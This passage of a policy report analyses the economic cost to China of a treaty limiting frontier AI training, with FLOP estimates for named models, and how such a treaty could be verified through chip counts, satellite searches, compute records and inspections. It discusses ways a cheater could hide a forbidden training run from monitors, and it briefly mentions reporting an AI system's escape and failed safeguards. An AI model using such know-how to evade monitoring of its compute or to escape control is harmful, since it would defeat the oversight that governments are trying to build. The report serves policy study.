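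The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats the programme and shows why Beijing needs it. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government admits that demand is sluggish, population changes threaten growth, and property and local government debt remain dangerous. It still wants to double income per person between 2020 and 2035. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI by itself. The nearest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which the government hopes will rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. The plan lists this as an expectation, whereas its targets for grain and carbon are binding.

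Other official figures for AI are much larger. Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The industry ministry plans to roughly quadruple the country's AI computing power by then. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) puts the accompanying investment at 3.8 trillion yuan, about $534 billion, over five years, though this covers networks and other information infrastructure as well as AI data centres.

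China's AI industry is still small relative to its economy. A government research academy valued the industry at 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% in a year (Tang, 2026, *China's AI industry scale exceeds $167 billion in 2025, up 40%*). That is less than 1% of China's GDP that year, which was 140.19 trillion yuan (NDRC, 2026, *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan*). Even this overstates the industry's share if the industry figure counts sales, since GDP counts only value added. Using a wider definition, another institute under the industry ministry estimated the industry at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*). Officials could therefore cite the larger figure to argue that a treaty would be ruinous, or the smaller one to support it.

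### Targets and measured gains

Daily use of China's AI models grew from about 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026). Tokens are the fragments of text or other data that a model reads and writes. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported that the figure had passed 500 trillion by June. So large a jump in three months may partly reflect a change in what was counted.

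It is harder to say how many businesses use AI in a way that matters. In July 2026 the NDRC claimed average adoption of over 80% in the main sectors of the economy, according to Exame's *Indústria de IA da China supera RMB 1 trilhão* (2026). Five months later an industry ministry official put adoption among major manufacturers at just over 30%, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The two agencies may be measuring different things, but manufacturing is the sector AI Plus is supposed to transform, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the programme's progress.

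Profits have lagged further behind. The consultancy Accenture found that 88% of Chinese firms that had run AI pilots had moved beyond the trial stage, up from 46% a year earlier, but very few had seen a large financial benefit. *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Accenture mainly blamed the cost of tokens. The previous year's survey, described in Yicai's *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*, also found organisational problems. Only a third of firms had redesigned how they worked, and 15% were good at sorting the data that AI systems need. Accenture sells advice on these problems, so it has some interest in finding them.

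Academic evidence is more encouraging. Jian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The sustainability payoff of AI*, compared listed Chinese companies between 2011 and 2023 and found that heavier use of AI raised total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Almost all of that period came before Chinese companies had large language models, so the gains came from older and much smaller systems, such as those that inspect products or forecast demand. No proposed training limit would restrict these systems.

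AI has so far produced little measurable growth in the West, as in China. In a survey of companies in four Western countries, over 80% said AI had not affected their productivity or employment in the previous three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, *Firm Data on AI*, 2026). The firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

How much China would lose under a treaty depends on why the gains have been small. If companies are slow to reorganise, better models would not help them much for some years, so China would lose little without them. If today's models are too unreliable for most work, most of the growth Beijing is counting on would come from models that the treaty forbids. The Accenture surveys favour the first explanation, but they covered only the models firms already had and could not show what those firms would do with better ones.

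### Banning new frontier training

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how tight the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is. A model's parameters are the numbers it adjusts as it learns. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them but uses only about 37 billion to process any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model. The total is

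6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or more than three times the ceiling. To comply, DeepSeek could have used the same design but trained it on only 4.5 trillion tokens, or kept all the data and cut the active parameters to about 11 billion. Either way the model would have been noticeably worse.

Two Chinese models from early 2026 went further over the line. The estimates below use the parameter and token counts that the developers published.

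| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 6.8 |

The estimate for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 includes both the training of an earlier model and Moonshot's further training of that model. All three estimates leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so the true totals are higher.

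A ban at 10^24 would therefore stop China's leading AI companies from training successors on this scale. But these companies account for a small part of the industry. According to the breakdown Tang reports, models brought in 7% of the industry's 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, or about 84 billion yuan. Applications accounted for 55% and infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, for 38%. Developers could also keep selling the models they had, so a ban would not wipe out even the 7%. The banned training runs also cost little by the industry's standards. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for V3's final training run would have cost about $5.6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments.

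Companies could probably keep adapting existing models to their own work too, provided the treaty counts the new training separately from the original run. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on an extra 10 billion tokens of, say, hospital records or engineering manuals takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, below the 10^22 at which the draft would require approval. The rule for counting FLOP may well matter more to China's economy than the ceiling itself, because adding the two runs together would make every adaptation of DeepSeek-V3 illegal and extend the ban to much of AI Plus.

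A ban on new training would do less harm than any other kind of limit to a strategy that relies on spreading AI through industry. Chinese officials describe their strategy this way. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, called broad adoption "key to translating high-tech advances into momentum for development", in remarks posted by TEDA, a development zone in Tianjin. A commentary in the South China Morning Post noted that the AI Plus directive does not set artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of work, as a goal.

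The economic cost of a limit on computing power alone would also fall considerably over time. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained below such a limit. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, Chinese companies could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after about 13 months and GLM-5 after about 21. But a treaty without research restrictions, the version that would cost China least, would also do the least to stop dangerous models from being built.

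### Capping total computing power

A cap on China's total AI computing power would conflict with Beijing's current expansion. China had 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, two and a half times as much as a year earlier, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. One exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The government's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, so a freeze at the September level would leave the country with about a quarter of the capacity it plans to have.

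Most of the capacity lost to a freeze would have gone to running models rather than training them. Interfax quotes Liu Wenqiang, of a research centre under the industry ministry, as expecting 85% of China's AI computing in 2030 to be used this way. Under the ministry's target, that would be about 8,300 exaflops. A freeze at today's total would leave China with less than a third of the computing power it wants for its factories, phones and public services, even if it banned training completely.

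Training a single model takes little of this capacity. If every AI chip in China could work on one job at its full rated speed, the country would complete the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3 in about 21 minutes. No real system could do this, since the chips sit in separate data centres and training never reaches their rated speed. Even so, a cap on total capacity would be a blunt way to limit training. A cap low enough to make a run of 10^24 FLOP impossible would mean China could hardly use AI at all, and a cap that leaves room for ordinary use would also leave room for many forbidden runs.

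The cost would depend on where the ceiling was set. A ceiling near the 2030 target would cost nothing until about 2030. A ceiling at America's present capacity would give China some room to grow. China has 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States has 46%, according to Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). If AI computing is divided in roughly the same way, China could about double its AI computing capacity before reaching that ceiling.

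Some of the planned capacity may not be worth much. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that data centres built under China's programme to move computing to its western provinces have stood idle, and that operators have struggled to sell their capacity. The government has worried about this for some time. Days after AI Plus appeared, an NDRC official promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI, and Fortune connected his remarks with Xi Jinping's warning against excessive investment by local governments. A generous cap might help Beijing stop provinces from wasting money. But Beijing can cut waste without a treaty and reverse its decision when demand picks up, so this is a weak reason to accept a limit that foreigners enforce.

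The MIRI draft does not cap the total number of chips, so China could keep adding them in monitored facilities. Interfax counts 52 Chinese sites that already hold more than 10,000 AI chips each. Small companies whose own servers exceed the 16-H100 limit would have to rent computing power from a monitored data centre, and Beijing is already encouraging this as a way to save money.

### Banning research as well

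The draft's restrictions on research would cost China little in the first year but perhaps a great deal by the tenth, because Chinese companies could no longer make up for the training limit by finding better methods.

Research also makes AI cheaper to run. Accenture blamed the price of tokens for disappointing returns, and both the five-year plan and AI Plus call for more efficient ways to train and run models. Scher and colleagues want to restrict only research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. But a method that halves the computation a model needs to answer a factory's question will often reduce the computation needed for training too. This is especially true of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates huge numbers of answers to learn from. Inspectors would have to decide which papers and experiments to allow, and cautious inspectors would forbid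 many that Chinese manufacturers would want to use.

China has a further reason to dislike the treaty's research ban. It has fewer advanced chips than its American rivals and has relied heavily on clever methods to compensate. Unlike a limit on computing power, where China is weakest, a research ban would take away the resource in which it is strongest.

### Why better models may still matter

Beijing intends to move beyond today's models. The five-year plan that promotes adoption also calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The State Council wants AI to speed up scientific discovery, and the plan gives considerable space to robots that can work in unfamiliar surroundings. Today's models can do these things only in part. Sales of models grew by 189% in 2025, compared with 22% for applications, which suggests that customers were paying for the improvements.

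A simple way to think about the cost is

E = A × s

where A is what AI would add to the economy without a treaty and s is the share of it that requires forbidden models. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* repeats a projection that AI will contribute more than 11 trillion yuan to GDP by 2035. If a tenth of that depends on new frontier models, the treaty costs 1.1 trillion yuan, or about 0.8% of China's GDP in 2025. If half does, it costs 5.5 trillion, or 3.9%. The first would be a painful but bearable price for a treaty that officials thought important. The second would be more than four times the size of today's core AI industry.

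Nobody has measured s, and A is a forecast by people who want AI to succeed. Both would probably rise with time, because a country can find many new uses for existing models at first but eventually runs out. The length of the agreement therefore affects E almost as much as its contents, and China would find it much easier to give up five years of better models than thirty. Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt that lasts decades. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new international organisation would set the conditions for raising the limit.

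If American companies also stopped, they would share some of the loss. Chinese firms would then not fall behind foreign competitors because of the treaty, and Chinese models that are already good and cheap might sell well for longer. This benefit belongs under D, the value of the rival's restraint, and could offset a good part of E for the companies involved. It would not help those who need better AI, such as a Chinese hospital waiting for a better diagnostic system.

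### Keeping costly economic rules

China has accepted and largely kept one set of international rules with high economic stakes, those of the World Trade Organization. When it joined in December 2001, it agreed to lower its tariffs, open protected industries and let other members challenge its policies before international panels. It has usually changed a policy after losing a case. In 2014 the organisation ruled against China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and China scrapped the quotas and export duties the following year. Timothy Webster's *Paper Compliance* (2014) found that China generally amended the measures it was told to, though some of the changes did little to open its markets.

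Beijing's record at the World Trade Organization shows that it can keep rules that hurt powerful industries at home. But those rules came with access to export markets that made China much richer, and members that win a case can impose tariffs if the loser does nothing. High economic stakes were the reason to comply with trade rules, but under an AI limit they would be a reason to cheat unless the side payments or penalties were very large.

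The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent, because it required China to stop making something useful. The protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and insulating foam. China stayed out at first because it was about to put refrigerators into hundreds of millions of homes, and because rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. The protocol already gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to comply, but China and India also wanted money.

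In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol the following year. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out would have limited China's CFC trade. In 1999 the fund approved $150 million to close China's CFC factories over the next decade, and China ended nearly all production in July 2007, two and a half years before its deadline. This looks like a successful bargain on material terms, and it could have worked even if Chinese officials did not care about ozone for its own sake.

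Someone later broke the ban on CFC-11, a gas used to blow foam. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions had been rising since about 2012, although every country was supposed to have stopped making the gas by 2010. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, along with models of the wind, to estimate where the gas had come from. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes either way. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

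The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam makers and found 18 companies that admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. Beijing inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019, annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014 to 2017 level, to roughly 5,000 tonnes, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021). That was slightly below their level before the cheating began.

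The episode supports the idea that China will give up a profitable technology if others pay for the change, and that outsiders can enforce the bargain by finding and publicising violations. Emissions rose while the chance of detection (p in the formula for keeping an agreement) seemed low, and fell once it proved high. Exposure worked without trade sanctions, which suggests that Beijing cared about its reputation, although it also stood to lose future payments from the fund. The violators were apparently small companies rather than the state, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

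Foam makers, however, could switch to other chemicals, and the fund could cover the modest extra cost. A company that needs a more capable model has no such substitute and could only wait for better methods, which the treaty might also forbid. Even one per cent of China's planned spending on information infrastructure, 38 billion yuan or about $5.3 billion, is some 35 times what the fund approved for closing the CFC factories. Access to American chips might be more practical compensation than cash.

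The bigger difference is that a training run is harder to detect than CFC-11 emissions. CFC-11 drifts across the Yellow Sea, where a South Korean station can measure it without China's permission. Even so, the illegal emissions went on for about five years before anyone reported the global rise. A training run gives off only heat, and a data centre gives off much the same heat when it runs models for customers.

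## Dual use and the cost of letting inspectors in

A training run releases nothing into the air that a foreign station could measure, so an AI limit would require intrusive verification, meaning checks that need access to another country's sites, equipment or records. Inspectors could probably tell whether a declared Chinese data centre was carrying out a very large training run. Finding a small, hidden data centre would be much harder, and inspectors would have little chance of catching a forbidden experiment on a handful of chips.

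The better the inspectors did their job, the more they would learn about China's models, its chip supply and perhaps its armed forces. American companies would face the same problem with Chinese inspectors.

### Why no level of inspection may be acceptable

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their forces, even though they could save a great deal of money, because inspections can threaten their security. A state could end its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting it look wherever it liked, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

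Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If we ignore the fact that states value future gains less than present ones, the first state keeps the agreement when

W × [q + p(1 − q)] ≥ qV − k

W is the reward for staying in the agreement. q is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and p is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is the value of success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, since the other side finds out about the cheating either when the programme succeeds or when monitoring detects it.

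Suppose W is 10, V is 50 and k is 1. Then p must be at least a third if a secret programme has a one in ten chance of success, and nearly nine tenths if the chance is one in five. A country that already has good engineers and plenty of chips could train a forbidden model quickly, so an AI agreement would probably need a high p.

The inspected state will also limit how much it reveals, because a state that learns too much from inspections may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than the inspected state will allow, no level of inspection works for both sides.

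Coe and Vaynman find that two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether each was complying, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats ends up no better off militarily than it would have been without a deal, and both sides save the cost of an arms race in the meantime. The first chapter's formula for keeping an agreement treated the loss from exposure as fixed, but in Coe and Vaynman's analysis the other side can offer a larger reward for compliance. Inspection methods that protect secrets might therefore help an AI agreement more than harsher penalties would.

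A state that has stopped cheating can still look guilty, as Iraq did. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 1999 the press reported that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections for eavesdropping, which suggests that Iraq's fear had some basis. Washington could not be sure that the programmes had ended, and its uncertainty contributed to the invasion of 2003.

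States can also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted broad inspections because they would have revealed gaps in its forces. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. For most of its nuclear history, China has also had a weakness to hide, because its arsenal was small and protected partly by secrecy.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for closed states. Inspectors might discover corruption, economic weakness or divisions in the armed forces if the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. They learn little that is not already public in a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the sites. China falls somewhere in between, because its government is secretive but companies such as Alibaba and Tencent own many of the data centres that inspectors would visit.

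### Telling uses apart

The technology also affects how much inspectors need to see. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship looks unlike a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look gives away more when the technology is widely used.

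Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in a "dead zone" for arms control when it is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Five of the 24 technologies they studied fell into this zone at some point, including cyber weapons, drones and, from 1970, space technology. States reached almost no agreements to limit them. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

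Efforts to limit anti-satellite weapons ran into problems with both dual use and inspection. In 1978 Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said they would never use the shuttle that way but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that letting inspectors examine space systems could create an "unacceptable risk" of disclosing sensitive information.

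| | Telling forbidden from permitted activity | Use in the armed forces | Use in the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Easy, except for very small explosions | Narrow | Almost none |
| Chemical plants | Hard, because weapons and ordinary products can share equipment | Narrow | Very wide |
| AI data centres | Hard | Growing, and probably wide in future | Very wide |

The ratings for chemical plants follow Vaynman and Volpe, who do not rate nuclear tests separately. They discuss AI only as a forecast and place it in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from outside, and that governments will not want to reveal the code that would show the difference.

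But their forecast is about controlling military uses of AI, and a training limit poses a different problem. Inspectors would need to know only whether a model's training had exceeded the limit, not whether the model was meant for a hospital or a missile battery. The CTBT works the same way. Once China dropped its demand to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions, nobody had to judge what an explosion was for. A general training limit would make violations easier to recognise, but the data centres being inspected would still serve banks, factories and perhaps the army.

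Some Chinese scholars are wary of comparing AI to nuclear weapons at all. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that grouping the two together as "disruptive" technologies hides differences in their nature and effects. They also think that a Cold War picture of two powers leaves out everyone else. Leaving them out is a practical problem for inspectors, because many of the world's AI chips belong to owners who are neither American nor Chinese.

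### What China accepted before

In the CTBT talks, China tried to make on-site inspections hard to start. It objected to states requesting them based on evidence from their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. The United States had much better technical means than China and could choose what to reveal. China also wanted each inspection to need approval from two thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council (34 members, compared with 26 for a simple majority).

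Beijing had a recent reason to distrust American intelligence. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before a search in a Saudi port found no such ingredients.

China compromised on both points. Under the final text, states may use national technical means if they gather the information in line with international law. An inspection needs 30 votes, halfway between 26 and 34. The host may restrict access to sensitive places within the inspection area. Because the treaty is not in force, nobody has carried out such an inspection.

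The CWC goes much further. China has hosted hundreds of routine visits to its declared chemical plants. A member can also demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. Blocking an inspection of a suspected Chinese chemical weapons site would therefore take 31 votes, whereas under the nuclear test ban treaty an inspection after a suspected Chinese test would need 30 votes in favor.

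No member has ever used this right (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). China has accepted the principle of inspections almost anywhere, but it has therefore never had to open a secret military site under the CWC. Routine inspections in China are better evidence of what it will tolerate in practice.

On the instrumental reading, China accepted more inspection of chemical plants than of nuclear test sites because the plants held few military secrets, while the test sites held far more sensitive information, and because staying outside the CWC would have hurt its chemical trade. On the socialization reading, years of hosting inspectors gave Chinese officials and companies experience that could make inspections seem normal. China's slow progress with the CTBT's monitoring network offers some support for both readings. The treaty's organisation certified its first station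 in China in December 2016, twenty years after China signed, but no treaty in force required China to go even that far.

The instrumental reading explains the difference between the two treaties more simply, since China accepted closer inspection where it had less to hide. If the same rule applies to AI, Beijing might let inspectors into commercial data centres but not military ones.

### Counting the chips

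Under an AI agreement, each side would first declare its chips and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start doing this immediately. Chips might eventually report their own locations, so fewer visits would be needed, but engineers would first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with.

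Even the list of chips could show how many American chips had reached China in breach of US export controls, and how many usable chips China's own factories were producing. Beijing would probably want an amnesty for smuggled hardware before declaring it. If the army used some of the chips, the list would also reveal part of China's military computing to foreigners.

Outsiders already have rough figures for how many frontier AI chips exist and who owns them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

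A small error in the chip count could matter. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, takes about 29,000 chip-days, or roughly a month on 1,000 chips. Those 1,000 chips are less than one in a thousand of the chips Epoch attributes to China, if China's chips are about as powerful as H100s. The 16 H100s that the draft lets people keep outside monitored sites would need about five years for the same run.

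New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track production from the factory onwards and, if that failed, halt it. To track China's own chips, however, inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories that Beijing is trying to build up because of American export controls, and they would see how well those factories were doing.

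### Looking from outside

Other countries can use satellites to search for undeclared data centres without China's permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite searches reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch has located only 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it looked just for large facilities and relied on public sources. Intelligence agencies could probably find more.

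A limit as low as 10^24 FLOP has a serious weakness, because a site at the edge of what satellites reliably detect could complete a forbidden training run in about three days. At 10^26, a hundred times higher, the same site would need more than nine months, which would give spies and whistleblowers more time to discover it.

Records of electricity use could help find smaller sites, but they might also show foreigners how much power Chinese bases and weapons plants consume. Satellites would help to check that China's declarations were complete, but neither satellites nor electricity records can reliably show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would still have to visit the data centres.

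### Inside the data centre

Inspectors at a declared site would have to tell training from ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods of verification. Chips could record their own work, separate devices could monitor the data passing between chips, and other devices could monitor physical signs such as power use. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If all six were fully developed, any one could reveal a violation that the others had missed.

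Chips that record their own work could offer the clearest view of that work, but each side would have to trust the company that made them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged risks that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Separate devices that both governments had examined might be more acceptable. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

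Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires much less. Inspectors could allow fast communication within a small group of chips but slow its connection to other groups, so that the chips could still serve customers but not easily join a large training run. Each group would have to be too small to break the limit on its own. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment, but they wouldn't have to read the company's code.

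Similar changes have made arms control easier before. In 1964, American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos and looked different from space rockets. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of this change to the new differences between missiles and space rockets rather than to better satellites. Governments could also try to make AI data centres easier to tell apart.

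The greatest commercial risk for Chinese companies would be having their models' parameters (weights) copied. Anyone who copies the weights of an advanced model can run it without paying to train it. A company that already publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, has less to lose, but it may still want to protect unreleased models, private training data and methods. Inspectors might also find out which government agencies use a data centre.

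Under the CWC, the host of a challenge inspection can protect unrelated secrets by covering displays, logging off computers and removing papers. This would not work well at a data centre, where inspectors would be there to check what the computers are doing.

### Records of computing work

Data centres could also keep records of how they use their chips. Inspectors would verify some of these records by rerunning parts of the work, then check whether the remaining unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run.

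If the limit on training compute were low, the records would have to be extremely accurate. A site with 10,000 H100s has 3.65 million chip-days in a year. A training run of 10^24 FLOP uses 0.8% of them, so a developer could hide one in records that left 1% of chip-days unexplained. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 79%, so even fairly poor records should reveal it.

Rerunning the work would require the company's code and data, and sometimes its model weights. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on small computer clusters that both countries have secured, so that inspectors receive only the result of the check. Nobody has yet built a cluster that the US and China would both trust with their companies' secrets, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Until one exists, inspectors may have to either see company secrets or accept weak evidence.

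### People and research

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The CWC already lets inspectors interview people who work at chemical plants. Scher suggests that a government could oversee interviews with its own AI researchers to prevent misconduct, though the researchers may then be less willing to admit to a secret project. China would expose the names and work of its best AI researchers, some of whom may know about military programmes. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowing and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

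Interviews would be especially important for a ban on research, because small experiments leave little physical evidence. Scher cites a 2025 study that found researchers had developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all of them.

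Researchers still need larger experiments to learn whether a promising method works at scale, and these are easier to detect than small ones. Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage banned research, including resident auditors, automated code reviews and monitoring software on researchers' computers. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, but they work for the American government. Foreign auditors at a Chinese AI company would see its future products as well as any violations.

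Making frontier AI research illegal would probably deter many people whom inspectors would never reach. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies more to companies and independent researchers than to a secret government project, whose staff would be acting on official orders.

### Which limits could governments verify?

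Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, given enough political will. It is therefore too strong to say that no agreement with China could be verified. They also say that most of the methods they examine need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one signed once that research succeeds. This gives Beijing a reason to wait for better methods, even if it accepts the treaty's aim.

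Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they warn that cheaters could probably defeat both the chip-based methods and the separate monitoring devices until much more research is done. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and it concerns thousands of chips running for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, nine times the MIRI draft's limit, so their optimism does not fully apply to a limit that strict.

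Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could monitor declared sites and track new chips even if the limit were low. Finding hidden sites, they think, becomes impossible as the computing power needed for a violation falls. But if governments could track every new chip, they would mainly need to find hidden stocks left from before the agreement, and those chips would slowly become obsolete. Their analysis excludes political and commercial objections to inspections, which are a large part of China's problem.

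The technical papers suggest that governments could eventually verify a limit on very large training runs if China and the United States allowed inspections. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to verify because so few chips are needed to violate it, and a complete ban on research would be the hardest. The limits that are harder to verify would generally provide more protection against dangerous AI, so the one that inspectors could check most easily might not be strict enough.

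Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, argues against one fixed threshold and against sharing model parameters. His first objection has a good technical basis, because better training methods would gradually weaken a fixed threshold. But lowering the threshold makes violations harder to detect, and changing it often would give each government repeated chances to seek an advantage.

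Liu's objection to sharing parameters would rule out inspections that gave foreigners copies of Chinese models, but not necessarily every method of checking them. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas on chips where inspectors could run mutually approved tests without seeing the parameters. They doubt that today's chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government. A Chinese security official could therefore accept such tests in principle and still refuse to allow them now.

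Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate how they use AI than to limit the technology itself. Other countries can sometimes see the effects of a prohibited action without inspecting the system behind it, though only after the damage has occurred. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman also argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

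The United States and China have begun with steps that need little inspection. After their summit in September 2026, they planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping again, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short official account of the meeting added little detail. A rule about human involvement would be hard to check because a foreign government usually cannot tell from an attack whether a human approved it.

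Even the incident channel would require some disclosure. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to tell each other about. He thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that reports an AI system's escape may have to reveal what the system can do and how its safeguards failed.

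## Uncertain military value and the danger of losing control

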